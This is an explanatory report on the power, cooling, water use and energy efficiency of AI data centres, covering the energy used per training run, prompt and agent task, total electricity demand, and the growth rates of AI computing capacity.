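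| GB200, Meta's two-rack version | 144 | No allowance for components peaking at different times | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 101 | Reserved for inference, with power-sharing software | NVIDIA |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 136 | Reserved for inference, without that software | NVIDIA |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 | Maximum design power | NVIDIA, Supermicro |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 330 | Most the power equipment can supply | Huntington and Tu |

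NVIDIA projects that its software and careful site planning can fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same power budget. This is a vendor's projection, and it relies on inference workloads, which often leave GPUs below their power limits. Meta planned its cluster around training, which is more demanding. Its combined power tuning, which included lowering each GPU's power limit and making room for more GPUs, raised throughput by about 14%.

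### Why racks are moving to 800 volts

Two formulas explain the change:

current = power ÷ voltage

heat lost in a conductor = current² × resistance

A 227 kW rack needs about 4,200 amperes at 54 V, the voltage used inside today's NVIDIA racks, but only 284 amperes at 800 V. In the same conductor, the lower current would reduce heat loss by a factor of about 220. Engineers can also use thinner, cheaper cables and accept a smaller reduction in heat loss. Lee and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 kW racks manufacturers are planning would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 V, which is extremely hard to carry through a cabinet.

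Racks keep getting denser because the scale-up network uses copper links that work only over short distances. As NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* explains, a larger group of tightly linked GPUs therefore has to fit into a small space.

*Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) cites efficiency gains of up to 5% from 800 V DC, and up to 45% less copper. Efficiency probably isn't the main reason for the change, though. Engineers have proposed DC distribution for two decades, and most operators outside China have not found the business case convincing. Bizo attributes the new interest mainly to space. AC power supplies take up rack space that could hold more GPUs, and their DC replacements need at most a third of that space.

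The change is coming in stages. In the first, a separate "power rack" converts AC to 800 V DC for the computing racks beside it, which still step the voltage down to 54 V internally. Huntington and Tu scheduled production for the third quarter of 2026. They expect equipment that converts power for a whole row of racks from the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and equipment that converts 34,500 V AC directly to 800 V DC towards 2029. Ordinary AC distribution remains NVIDIA's default, and the company plans for it to coexist with 800 V DC.

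Safety is the main difficulty with direct current. An ordinary circuit breaker relies on alternating current dropping to zero, which happens 100 or 120 times a second, to interrupt it. Direct current doesn't do this, so an electric arc can keep burning. Electronic breakers can cut the current much faster, but Lee and colleagues say their cost, heat and long-term reliability still need work. The industry also lacks settled standards for high-power direct current. NVIDIA's connectors avoid part of the problem by keeping the cable unpowered until the plug has locked into place.

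### Why the load swings, and how operators smooth it

The chips in a large training run all wait for data at the same moments, and they draw much less power while they wait. These fluctuations add up across the chips, whereas those of unrelated cloud jobs largely cancel out. According to NVIDIA, a single rack's power draw swings between about 30% and 100% of full power within milliseconds. Across a large site, demand can rise and fall by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

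A grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment. Steep changes in load shift its voltage and frequency, which can damage transformers, generators and protective equipment, according to Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*. Generators on a grid also tend to oscillate against one another at certain frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can amplify the oscillation. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that limit the size of a site's load swings at different frequencies.

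A fluctuating load also wastes power in the site's own equipment, because converters are less efficient at low load. Joshi and colleagues modelled a load that alternates every half second between 5 kW and 0.5 kW. Efficiency from the rack's input to the chip was 89.45%, compared with 90.96% for a steady load with the same average. On 1,000 MW of IT power, the difference would waste about 17 MW. Real loads are less regular than the modelled one, so this figure is only a rough guide.

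Capacitors can absorb the fastest swings in power demand. Each 18.3 kW power supply in NVIDIA's power rack stores 1,200 joules. If its load alternates evenly between 30% and 100%, its capacitors must supply 35% of full power, or 6.4 kW, during each peak. They can do this for 0.19 seconds, which is long enough to cover the short waits within a training step but not a long pause. Supercapacitors store more energy and tolerate constant cycling, but *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that they cannot replace batteries when a site needs minutes of power.

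For longer swings, operators can install large batteries where the site meets the grid. Suppose a 1,000 MW site falls to 300 MW for ten seconds while a job saves a checkpoint. To hide the drop from the grid, the batteries must absorb

700 MW × 10 s = 7,000 MJ, or about 1.9 MWh

About 26 electric cars could store that much energy, but absorbing it repeatedly at 700 MW is hard. Frequent cycling wears batteries out, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling them as an open problem.

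*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds, so that one job's power peaks coincide with another's dips. The delay is negligible for a job that runs for hours, but the method can't help when one job fills the whole site. Jensen and colleagues combined filters with storage inside the rack. Their method requires no changes to the training software and wastes no power on filler work, but they tested it on a 10 kW prototype, less than a twentieth of a Vera Rubin rack's design power.

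At full scale, Meta used software that keeps GPU power draw up by running meaningless calculations whenever the real job leaves the GPUs idle. Engineers rejected a version that would start only when power dipped, because it needed large changes to the training software and the site's power sensors were too slow to trigger it. The version they chose runs all the time and measures how long its own instructions take. If they slow down, which means the real job needs the same circuits, the software reduces its calculations.

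On a training cluster that spanned the whole site, this removed the pulses caused by training and slowed the job by less than 3%, but it used extra electricity. Ardestani and colleagues measured a load of nearly 800 W per GPU from the filler work alone. If all 83,000 GPUs ran it at once, they would draw about 66 MW without doing any useful computation.

### Air, liquid and warm water

In an air-cooled data centre, fans blow cool air through the servers, and the warmed air passes over pipes of cold water. A chiller, which is a large refrigerator, often cools that water. This works well at 10 kW per rack but is impractical at 227 kW, because air holds so little heat. If the coolant warms by 10 °C on its way through the rack, removing 227 kW takes about 19 cubic metres of air per second, or 5.4 litres of water per second.

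Direct liquid cooling pumps coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop, which carries it outside. Buildings without the second loop can use a hybrid of liquid and air cooling. At Meta's site, which has no central liquid cooling, each GPU rack stands beside two racks of radiators and fans that move heat from the liquid into the room's air. Meta budgets about 3% of server power for these cooling racks.

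NVIDIA designed its Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks to accept water at 45 °C. The chips run hotter than that, so their heat still flows into the water. Outdoors, the water loses heat as long as it is warmer than the air. A dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, can bring the water down to 45 °C when the air is at 35 °C. If the racks needed water at 20 °C, a dry cooler could not supply it on a warm day. A chiller would have to move heat from the colder water into the warmer air, and its compressor uses a lot of electricity.

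NVIDIA says in its platform announcement that data centres can cool 45 °C water with outside air, but its planning documentation adds that a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year and chillers on the hottest days. Some of the other equipment still relies on cool air, which requires a separate, colder loop. Warm water therefore reduces chiller use, often greatly, but many sites will still have to install some chillers.

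### Electricity or water

Evaporation is an alternative to the chiller. Cooling towers let some of the warm water evaporate, and the vapour carries heat away. This uses little electricity but consumes water. The usual measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = litres of water the site uses in a year ÷ kilowatt-hours its computing hardware uses in a year

Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat. A site that shed all its heat this way would have a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of about 1.5 litres per kWh, plus the water it drains to keep minerals from building up. Such a site, with 1,000 MW of computing hardware at full load, would evaporate about 36 million litres a day. A chiller that moves five units of heat per unit of electricity could remove the same heat without evaporating any water, but it would need 200 MW of electricity.

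Most sites use evaporative cooling only in hot weather or not at all, so they consume far less water than full evaporation would. Amazon reported a WUE of 0.15 for its cloud data centres in 2024. A low WUE isn't always good for the region's water supply, because the measure omits the water that power stations use. A site that replaces cooling towers with chillers improves its WUE even if the power station supplying it evaporates more water as a result.

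### What PUE shows and what it misses

Large operators report PUE well below Uptime Institute's industry average of 1.52. For 2024, Google reported 1.09 and Amazon 1.15. These are fleet-wide averages that include many ordinary cloud sites, so they don't show how the newest AI sites perform. Epoch AI's capacity estimates for 99 AI sites imply a peak PUE of 1.3.

With 1,000 MW of IT power, a site with a PUE of 1.4 draws 1,400 MW and one with a PUE of 1.2 draws 1,200 MW. The 200 MW difference comes to 1.75 terawatt-hours a year at full load, or about 1.2 at a more typical 70%. If the grid connection is fixed at 1,400 MW, the site with a PUE of 1.2 could run 1,167 MW of computing hardware, 17% more than the other.

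However, PUE depends on which equipment the operator counts as computing hardware, and server fans are included. Suppose an air-cooled site uses 100 MW for its servers, 10 MW of it for fans, and 30 MW for everything else. Its PUE is 1.30. If liquid cooling saves 8 MW of fan power and nothing else changes, the site draws less electricity, but its PUE rises to 122 ÷ 92, or 1.33.

The move to 800 V can distort PUE in the same way. The first conversion inside a rack loses about 1.5% of the power, and PUE treats that loss as part of the computing load. If the operator moves the conversion into the building's electrical room, a PUE of 1.20 rises to 1.22 with no change in the electricity bill.

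PUE also leaves out power lost inside the racks and computing time lost to failures. In NVIDIA's example of a 100 MW site, the building takes 20 MW, for a respectable PUE of 1.25. Losses inside the racks take another 10 MW, and failures, restarts and checkpoints make a further 10 MW unavailable, which leaves 60 MW for AI work. Meta's filler calculations would probably lower, and so improve, the site's PUE, because they add to the IT power without adding as much to the overhead.

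## How much computing does a unit of electricity buy?

Two sites that draw the same power can do very different amounts of AI work. The amount depends on the chip's rated efficiency, the share of the chip's peak speed that a real job reaches, the power the rest of the building uses, and the number of operations a model needs to produce a useful answer.

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's speed by its power gives the operations it performs per joule. For a whole site,

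useful FLOP per joule = (peak FLOP/s ÷ watts per chip) × utilisation ÷ PUE

energy per answer = FLOP per answer ÷ useful FLOP per joule

A chip's power figure should include its share of the whole server's power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 chip alone at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum draw of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, which lowers the figure to 0.76 × 10¹². At 40% utilisation it falls to 0.30 × 10¹², and a PUE of 1.2 lowers it to 0.25 × 10¹², less than a fifth of the chip's rated efficiency. At that rate, a kilowatt-hour provides about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations.

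### The electricity for one training run

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s each and the same assumptions, works out as follows:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours

70 million hours × 1.3 kW × 1.2 = 110 GWh

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish the training run in 29 days while drawing 156 MW. That is about 109 GWh, enough to supply about 10,000 American households for a year. The assumed 40% utilisation is realistic, since Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3 run. However, the calculation leaves out lost time. If only 89% of the time went into useful training steps, as in Google's Gemini 2.5 run, the total could reach about 123 GWh.

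A 72-GPU rack of NVIDIA's Rubin, a 2026 chip, has a maximum design power of 3.15 kW per GPU. In the table, utilisation stays at 40% and PUE at 1.2.

| Chip | Number format | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | Power per chip with server (kW) | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.989 | 1.3 | 110 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.979 | 1.3 | 55 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4 | 3.15 | 66 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 | 3.15 | 15 |

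The energy figures for Rubin could be too high, because NVIDIA plans for 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100 MW site that uses its power-sharing software. At that site, 2.5 kW per GPU would lower the figures by a fifth, or by a third if the 100 MW includes cooling. The figures could also be too low, because memory and network speeds have not risen as much as 8-bit arithmetic speed, so 40% utilisation may be harder to reach on Rubin. At 25% utilisation and the same power, the 8-bit run would use 24 GWh.

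Real training runs can be larger. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 310 GWh for training Grok 4. At the efficiency of the 16-bit H100 example, that much electricity would power 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 310 GWh, which excludes the experiments behind the model, is 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

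### Chip efficiency and precision

Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading accelerators had improved by about 40% a year, which doubles it every two years. At that rate, efficiency would rise 3.8 times in the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin. The table shows a gain of 3.6 times in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.7 times in 16-bit. Epoch AI measured its trend in 16-bit arithmetic, so Rubin is well below the trend. NVIDIA has put most of the improvement into low-precision arithmetic, which helps only developers whose models tolerate it.

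Halving the number of bits also saves less energy in practice than the peak speeds suggest. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models whose parameters anyone can download. In 28 matched pairs, models with 8-bit parameters used 27% less GPU energy than those with 16-bit parameters, with no measurable change in benchmark scores. An H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, but inference spends much of its time reading memory, and smaller parameters do not by themselves shrink the KV cache.

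### What the makers' claims hold constant

Vahdat claims that Google's TPU 8t and 8i have up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, Ironwood, but doesn't specify the workload or number format. The TPU 8t's rated peak speed is 2.7 times Ironwood's, but Google rates the TPU 8t in 4-bit arithmetic and Ironwood in 8-bit. If the TPU 8t runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, as is common, it is only 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood in that format. If the performance-per-watt claim also compares 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, the change of format could account for the entire gain.

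Vahdat says Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years ago. This claim fits other evidence better, since a gain of 43% a year is close to Epoch AI's trend for chips. However, Vahdat doesn't define computing here either.

NVIDIA claims that a Vera Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 predecessor. The comparison uses the same model for both racks (Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model), with 32,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. NVIDIA labels the result "subject to change" and does not state the number format or how fast each user receives tokens.

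Faster hardware explains only part of the tenfold gap. A Rubin GPU reads memory about 2.4 times as fast as a GB200 GPU and does 4-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast, but it also draws more power. The rest of the gap probably comes from the response speed chosen for the comparison. When every user must get tokens quickly, the older rack can serve only a few users at a time and wastes most of its capacity. If users accepted slower answers, the gap would shrink.

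NVIDIA projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month, but this doesn't mean it will use a quarter of the electricity. If a GB200 system draws 144 kW, as Meta's engineers calculated, and a Rubin system draws 227 kW, energy use would fall by a factor closer to 2.5 than four.

### What changes the energy per answer

At the H100 efficiency worked out above, a short answer, which takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, uses 0.11 Wh. That efficiency assumes 40% utilisation, which decoding rarely approaches. At 10% utilisation and the same power draw, the answer uses 0.44 Wh.

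Batching, or serving many users together, makes the largest difference, because output rises much faster than power. Luo, Li and colleagues measured this in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), using a server with two GPUs and a 27-billion-parameter model. As traffic rose from 1 to 16 requests per second, the server's power rose by 16% and its output almost quadrupled, so the energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules. When the same server worked on one mathematics problem at a time, each token used about 30 joules, 32 times as much as in the busiest test.

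Many alarming estimates come from tests that run one request at a time instead of batching them. Oviedo and colleagues compared published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B after adjusting for number format. A benchmark without batching gave 1.01 Wh per query, while tests closer to commercial conditions gave 0.04 to 0.05 Wh.

Mixture-of-experts models save energy by doing less arithmetic. If a model has 26 billion parameters and uses 4 billion per token, a token takes about 8 billion operations instead of 52 billion. Memory traffic falls by less, because the tokens in a large batch go to different experts and the chips still have to read most of the experts from memory.

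Reasoning models use more energy because they write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Yang and Armour compared the same model with and without this "thinking" in 44 cases and found that it multiplied GPU energy by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points. In eight of the 44 cases, the score fell, partly because models reached the test's length limit before finishing. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports energy ratios from 1.7 to 14.3, but it compares different models of similar size, so other differences between the models may also affect the ratios.

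Tokens late in a long answer also cost more than early ones, because the chip reads the whole KV cache for each new token. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for this by counting operations and memory reads. In simplified form, writing n tokens after a prompt of p tokens takes

energy = a × n + b × (p × n + n² ÷ 2)

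where a is the fixed cost of a token and b is the cost of reading one earlier token from the cache. Suppose that reading 10,000 cached tokens costs as much as the fixed part, and the prompt has 1,000 tokens. A 20,000-token answer then takes about 37 times as much energy as a 1,000-token answer, not 20 times. The full formula predicted measurements on 13 models with an average error of 12%.

Yang and Armour found that on busy servers, energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the start and the end of very long outputs. As the conversations grew, their caches filled the memory and the server could handle only a fifth to a third as many at once, while GPU power hardly fell. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that thinking changed the energy per token by less than 1%. However, they ran one problem at a time, so longer answers could not reduce the number handled at once, and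 the answers averaged about 10,000 tokens at most. The results from busy servers are the better guide to commercial services.

### Measured energy per request

Google published the most complete figure for energy per prompt from a company's own service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, their host computers' processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle reserve machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, the user's own device and the network outside the data centre. When Google counted only active accelerators in the most efficient tenth of its data centres, the figure was 0.10 Wh.

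OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what that figure covers. Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters, counting the whole server and the data centre's overhead (PUE). Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. These figures agree reasonably well for short chats.

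Longer tasks use more energy. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer from 300 to 5,000 tokens, their estimate rose to 3.9 Wh. That is probably too low, because they assumed that servers don't slow down during very long answers. Our World in Data reports International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates of 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an AI agent and about 50 Wh for one with reasoning. Both figures cover only the GPUs.

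Luo and colleagues measured an agent as it fixed bugs in real software. A task used about 830 Wh on average, as much as 3,500 median Gemini prompts. The GPUs accounted for only 56% of the server's power, and the CPUs stayed busy running tests and commands while the GPUs waited. But this was one small server working on one task at a time, whereas a commercial provider would interleave many. Each task produced about 51,000 tokens, which would have used only 13 Wh at the energy per token of the server's busiest test. That figure is too low for an agent because the test used short chats, which needed far less rereading. The energy per task in a well-run data centre probably lies between 13 and 830 Wh.

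| Request | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Whole service, with idle machines and cooling | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Typical query to a large model | 0.31 | Estimate for a busy server, with PUE | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Long reasoning query | 3.9 | Estimate for a busy server, with PUE | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Agent request with reasoning | About 50 | IEA estimate, GPUs only | Our World in Data |
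| Competition mathematics problem, with thinking | 87 | Whole server, one problem at a time, no cooling plant | Luo and colleagues |
| Software task by an agent | 830 | Whole server, one task at a time, no cooling plant | Luo and colleagues |

Agents use so much energy mainly because the model works through everything so far each time an agent runs a command or opens a file. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports 3.2 billion tokens of coding-agent use in eight weeks, of which the model wrote only about 0.4%. Most of the rest came from the cache, which takes much less energy than processing the text afresh but still takes some. By the formula of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, an agent's request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one, or 4.8 times if the server keeps the cache between steps. Keeping the cache removes 93% of the prefill energy, but the model still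 has to read it for every token it writes.

Energy per token is therefore a poor measure for agents, and so is energy per request if the agent often fails. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests energy per successful task instead. Yang and Armour calculated a similar measure, GPU energy per correct answer, for problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. Among models that solved more than 80% of the problems, it ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh.

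### Why a median prompt can mislead

Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. The median describes a typical prompt well, but total electricity use depends on the average, which Google did not publish. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 GWh. If one in ten were a long reasoning query, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh, but the median query would still be an ordinary one.

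Google's figure is also a median based on each model's average energy use, not on the energy use of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. A long conversation and a one-line question to the same model therefore count the same. If Google sent 40% of prompts to a model that uses much more energy, the published figure might not change.

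Google reports that the median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The model that handles the median prompt can change from year to year, so part of the fall may come from moving most users to a smaller model. That saves energy, but it doesn't mean the same model became 33 times as efficient.

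Ordinary chats account for little of AI's total electricity use. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, that would be enough for 1.8 trillion prompts a day, or more than 200 for every person on Earth. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. Most of the electricity must go to training, research, longer tasks and other kinds of AI.

### Total electricity use and emissions

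Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused sites grew by 50%. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total and AI-focused sites about 0.5%. In its central projection, the IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, with AI-focused use tripling.

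Other totals are much higher. The Energy Institute, an industry body, gives 788 TWh for 2025. Its figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably explains more than half of the gap. It also relies on assumptions about how much of the installed capacity operators use.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. McCarthy, writing for Canary Media, cites the Energy Institute's figure of nearly 313 TWh for 2025. One year's growth is too small to explain the difference. The laboratory's main estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

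That estimate is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If both were right, all other countries together would use about 300 TWh in 2030, hardly more than they do now. The estimates probably differ because Smith and colleagues start from planned equipment shipments and do not model shortages of grid power, while the IEA expects bottlenecks to slow construction. The laboratory's result also depends heavily on how busy inference servers are. Raising these servers' assumed activity and idle power from 20% to 30% of the maximum adds 133 TWh to the 2030 estimate, and companies publish little data that would show which value is right.

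The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total. Data centres now produce less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that. Ostrovsky notes that data centres get about 65% of their energy from non-renewable sources, compared with 57% for the US grid, because many new sites burn natural gas.

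Companies' own emission figures, like their energy figures, depend on what they include. Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for its median prompt. This figure includes a credit for the clean energy Google buys, which lowers its emissions from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Without that credit, the same prompt would come to about 0.09 grams, based on the emissions of the grids that supply its data centres.

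### Does efficiency lower total use or raise it?

Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the energy per task halves, total use falls unless people respond by running at least twice as many tasks, or more demanding ones. Economists call that response the rebound effect.

Oviedo and colleagues expect efficiency to restrain growth in energy use. They identify improvements in models, software and hardware that together could cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. In their scenario where one query in ten is long, even modest improvements would cut energy use from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh a day, close to the level without any long queries. They also point to failed predictions, such as a 1999 forecast that the internet would use half of US electricity by 2010. Data centres' share peaked at around 2%. A 2015 projection put data centre use at 8,000 TWh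 in 2030, roughly eight times what the IEA now expects.

Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* gives a good reason to doubt that the energy savings of the 2010s can be repeated. Much of that saving came from moving work out of companies' inefficient server rooms into hyperscale sites, which AI companies already use. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused sites rose by half in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Even with chips becoming 40% more efficient a year, the electrical power needed to run each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year.

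In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) argues that generating simple text can't explain the projected growth. Data centres already use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The forecasts therefore depend on new uses such as agents, which cheaper computing helps to make affordable.

None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth, since better models would have attracted users anyway. Electricity is also a fairly small part of the cost. Yang and Armour put the price of the GPUs they compared at $24,000 to $34,000 for a given output, and the electricity to run them at $500 to $1,700 a year. Cheaper electricity alone would hardly change what users pay. But most improvements that save energy, such as batching and smaller models, also get more answers out of each chip, which lowers the price much more.

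Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that a rebound could raise total electricity use, but their scenarios fix the number of queries, so the scenarios cannot show whether it will. For now, many operators are short of power and have more demand than they can serve. An operator with a 1,000 MW grid connection who installs chips that are twice as efficient will probably run twice as much computing and still draw 1,000 MW. Efficiency gains would begin to lower electricity use only if demand for computing grew more slowly than efficiency.

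## How fast is computing capacity growing, and what could slow it?

Estimates of how fast AI computing is growing range from 2.5-fold to fivefold a year. They differ mainly because they measure different things: the chips sold, the work that all the world's chips could do for AI agents, the largest single site, or the arithmetic in one training run.

### Four growth rates

The broadest measure is the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates from sales data that this has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because NVIDIA had recorded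 no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Meanwhile, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter. Their combined computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

Each quarter's sales add to the existing stock of chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that this stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Its growth has since slowed to about the same rate as growth in sales. In the year to mid-2026, the stock grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

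Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over that same year. The estimate combines chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip runs models, rather than its peak arithmetic speed. Agents work with long texts, so they depend heavily on memory speed, and newer chips run them much better than their arithmetic ratings suggest. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the computing power of the largest single site, using the record-holders since August 2024. It grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This happens to equal Emberson's figure for the world's stock, which is a separate measure. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, at 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Computing power per watt at the record sites has therefore risen about 43% a year, close to the rate at which chips become more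 efficient.

The computing used for training runs has grown fastest over the long term. Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. For notable AI models of all kinds, Our World in Data puts growth at 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Researchers estimate the computing used in a run by multiplying the operations per token by the number of tokens, or the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. Companies often keep these inputs secret, and about half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

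| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | 9 months | Chip sales |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× in the year to mid-2026 | 5½ months | Chip sales and inference tests |
| Computing power of the largest site | 3.3× since August 2024 | 7 months | Satellite images, permits, company statements |
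| Training compute of leading language models | 5× since 2020 | 5 months | Disclosures and estimates for individual models |

The known record for training compute has recently grown much more slowly than fivefold a year. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest estimate since then is 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an increase of about 1.7-fold a year. A larger run may be missing from the data. A shortage of large sites can't explain the slowdown, because Stargate Abilene could train GPT-6 Astra in two weeks at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed.

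### An extrapolation to 2028

Colossus 2, the largest site in late November 2026, had about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If the record keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, then 1.1 years later, on 1 January 2028, it will be

1.475 million × 3.3^1.1 ≈ 5.5 million H100-equivalents

The growth rate is uncertain because it comes from only about ten records, each an estimate. Epoch AI randomly varied the data within their likely errors and refitted the line 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which gives a range of 3.7 to 8.9 million. The starting figure could also be wrong by a factor of about 1.3. If both errors were in the same direction, the range would be 2.8 to 11.5 million.

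The progress of sites under construction points to the low end, and over so short a period it is a better guide than the trend line. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to hold the record on that date, with 3.7 million. Reaching 5.5 million with Rubin GPUs would take about 2 GW of IT power. Of the largest projects on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have that much first, in the second quarter of 2028.

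### Electricity

A large site can wait years for a grid connection, especially if the utility must first build new lines or substations. Many operators therefore generate some of their own power, usually from natural gas. xAI, for example, ran mobile gas turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 while it waited for more grid power.

This kind of power can be expensive, but AI companies can afford it. Epoch AI put the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $6.4 billion per gigawatt each year. A gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $440 million at $50 per megawatt-hour, so doubling the price would raise the combined annual cost of capital and electricity by about 6%. Leaving a finished one-gigawatt site idle for a month would waste more than $500 million of the capital cost.

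Electricity is therefore more likely to delay particular sites than to stop growth. On-site power is also limited because turbine makers have long order backlogs and gas plants need pipelines and air permits. The IEA's projection for 2030 already allows for such bottlenecks. So far, though, the richest companies have doubled the power record every ten months.

### Construction time and local opposition

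Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Some are much faster. Colossus 2 had no computing power in February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by 19 October.

Even so, a shortage of suitable buildings has sometimes delayed the use of chips. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the risk of having "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because the company lacked buildings with power and cooling. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* collects this and similar remarks by other executives. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai named power, land and supply chains as constraints in February 2026. These executives know their own bottlenecks, but they have an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply.

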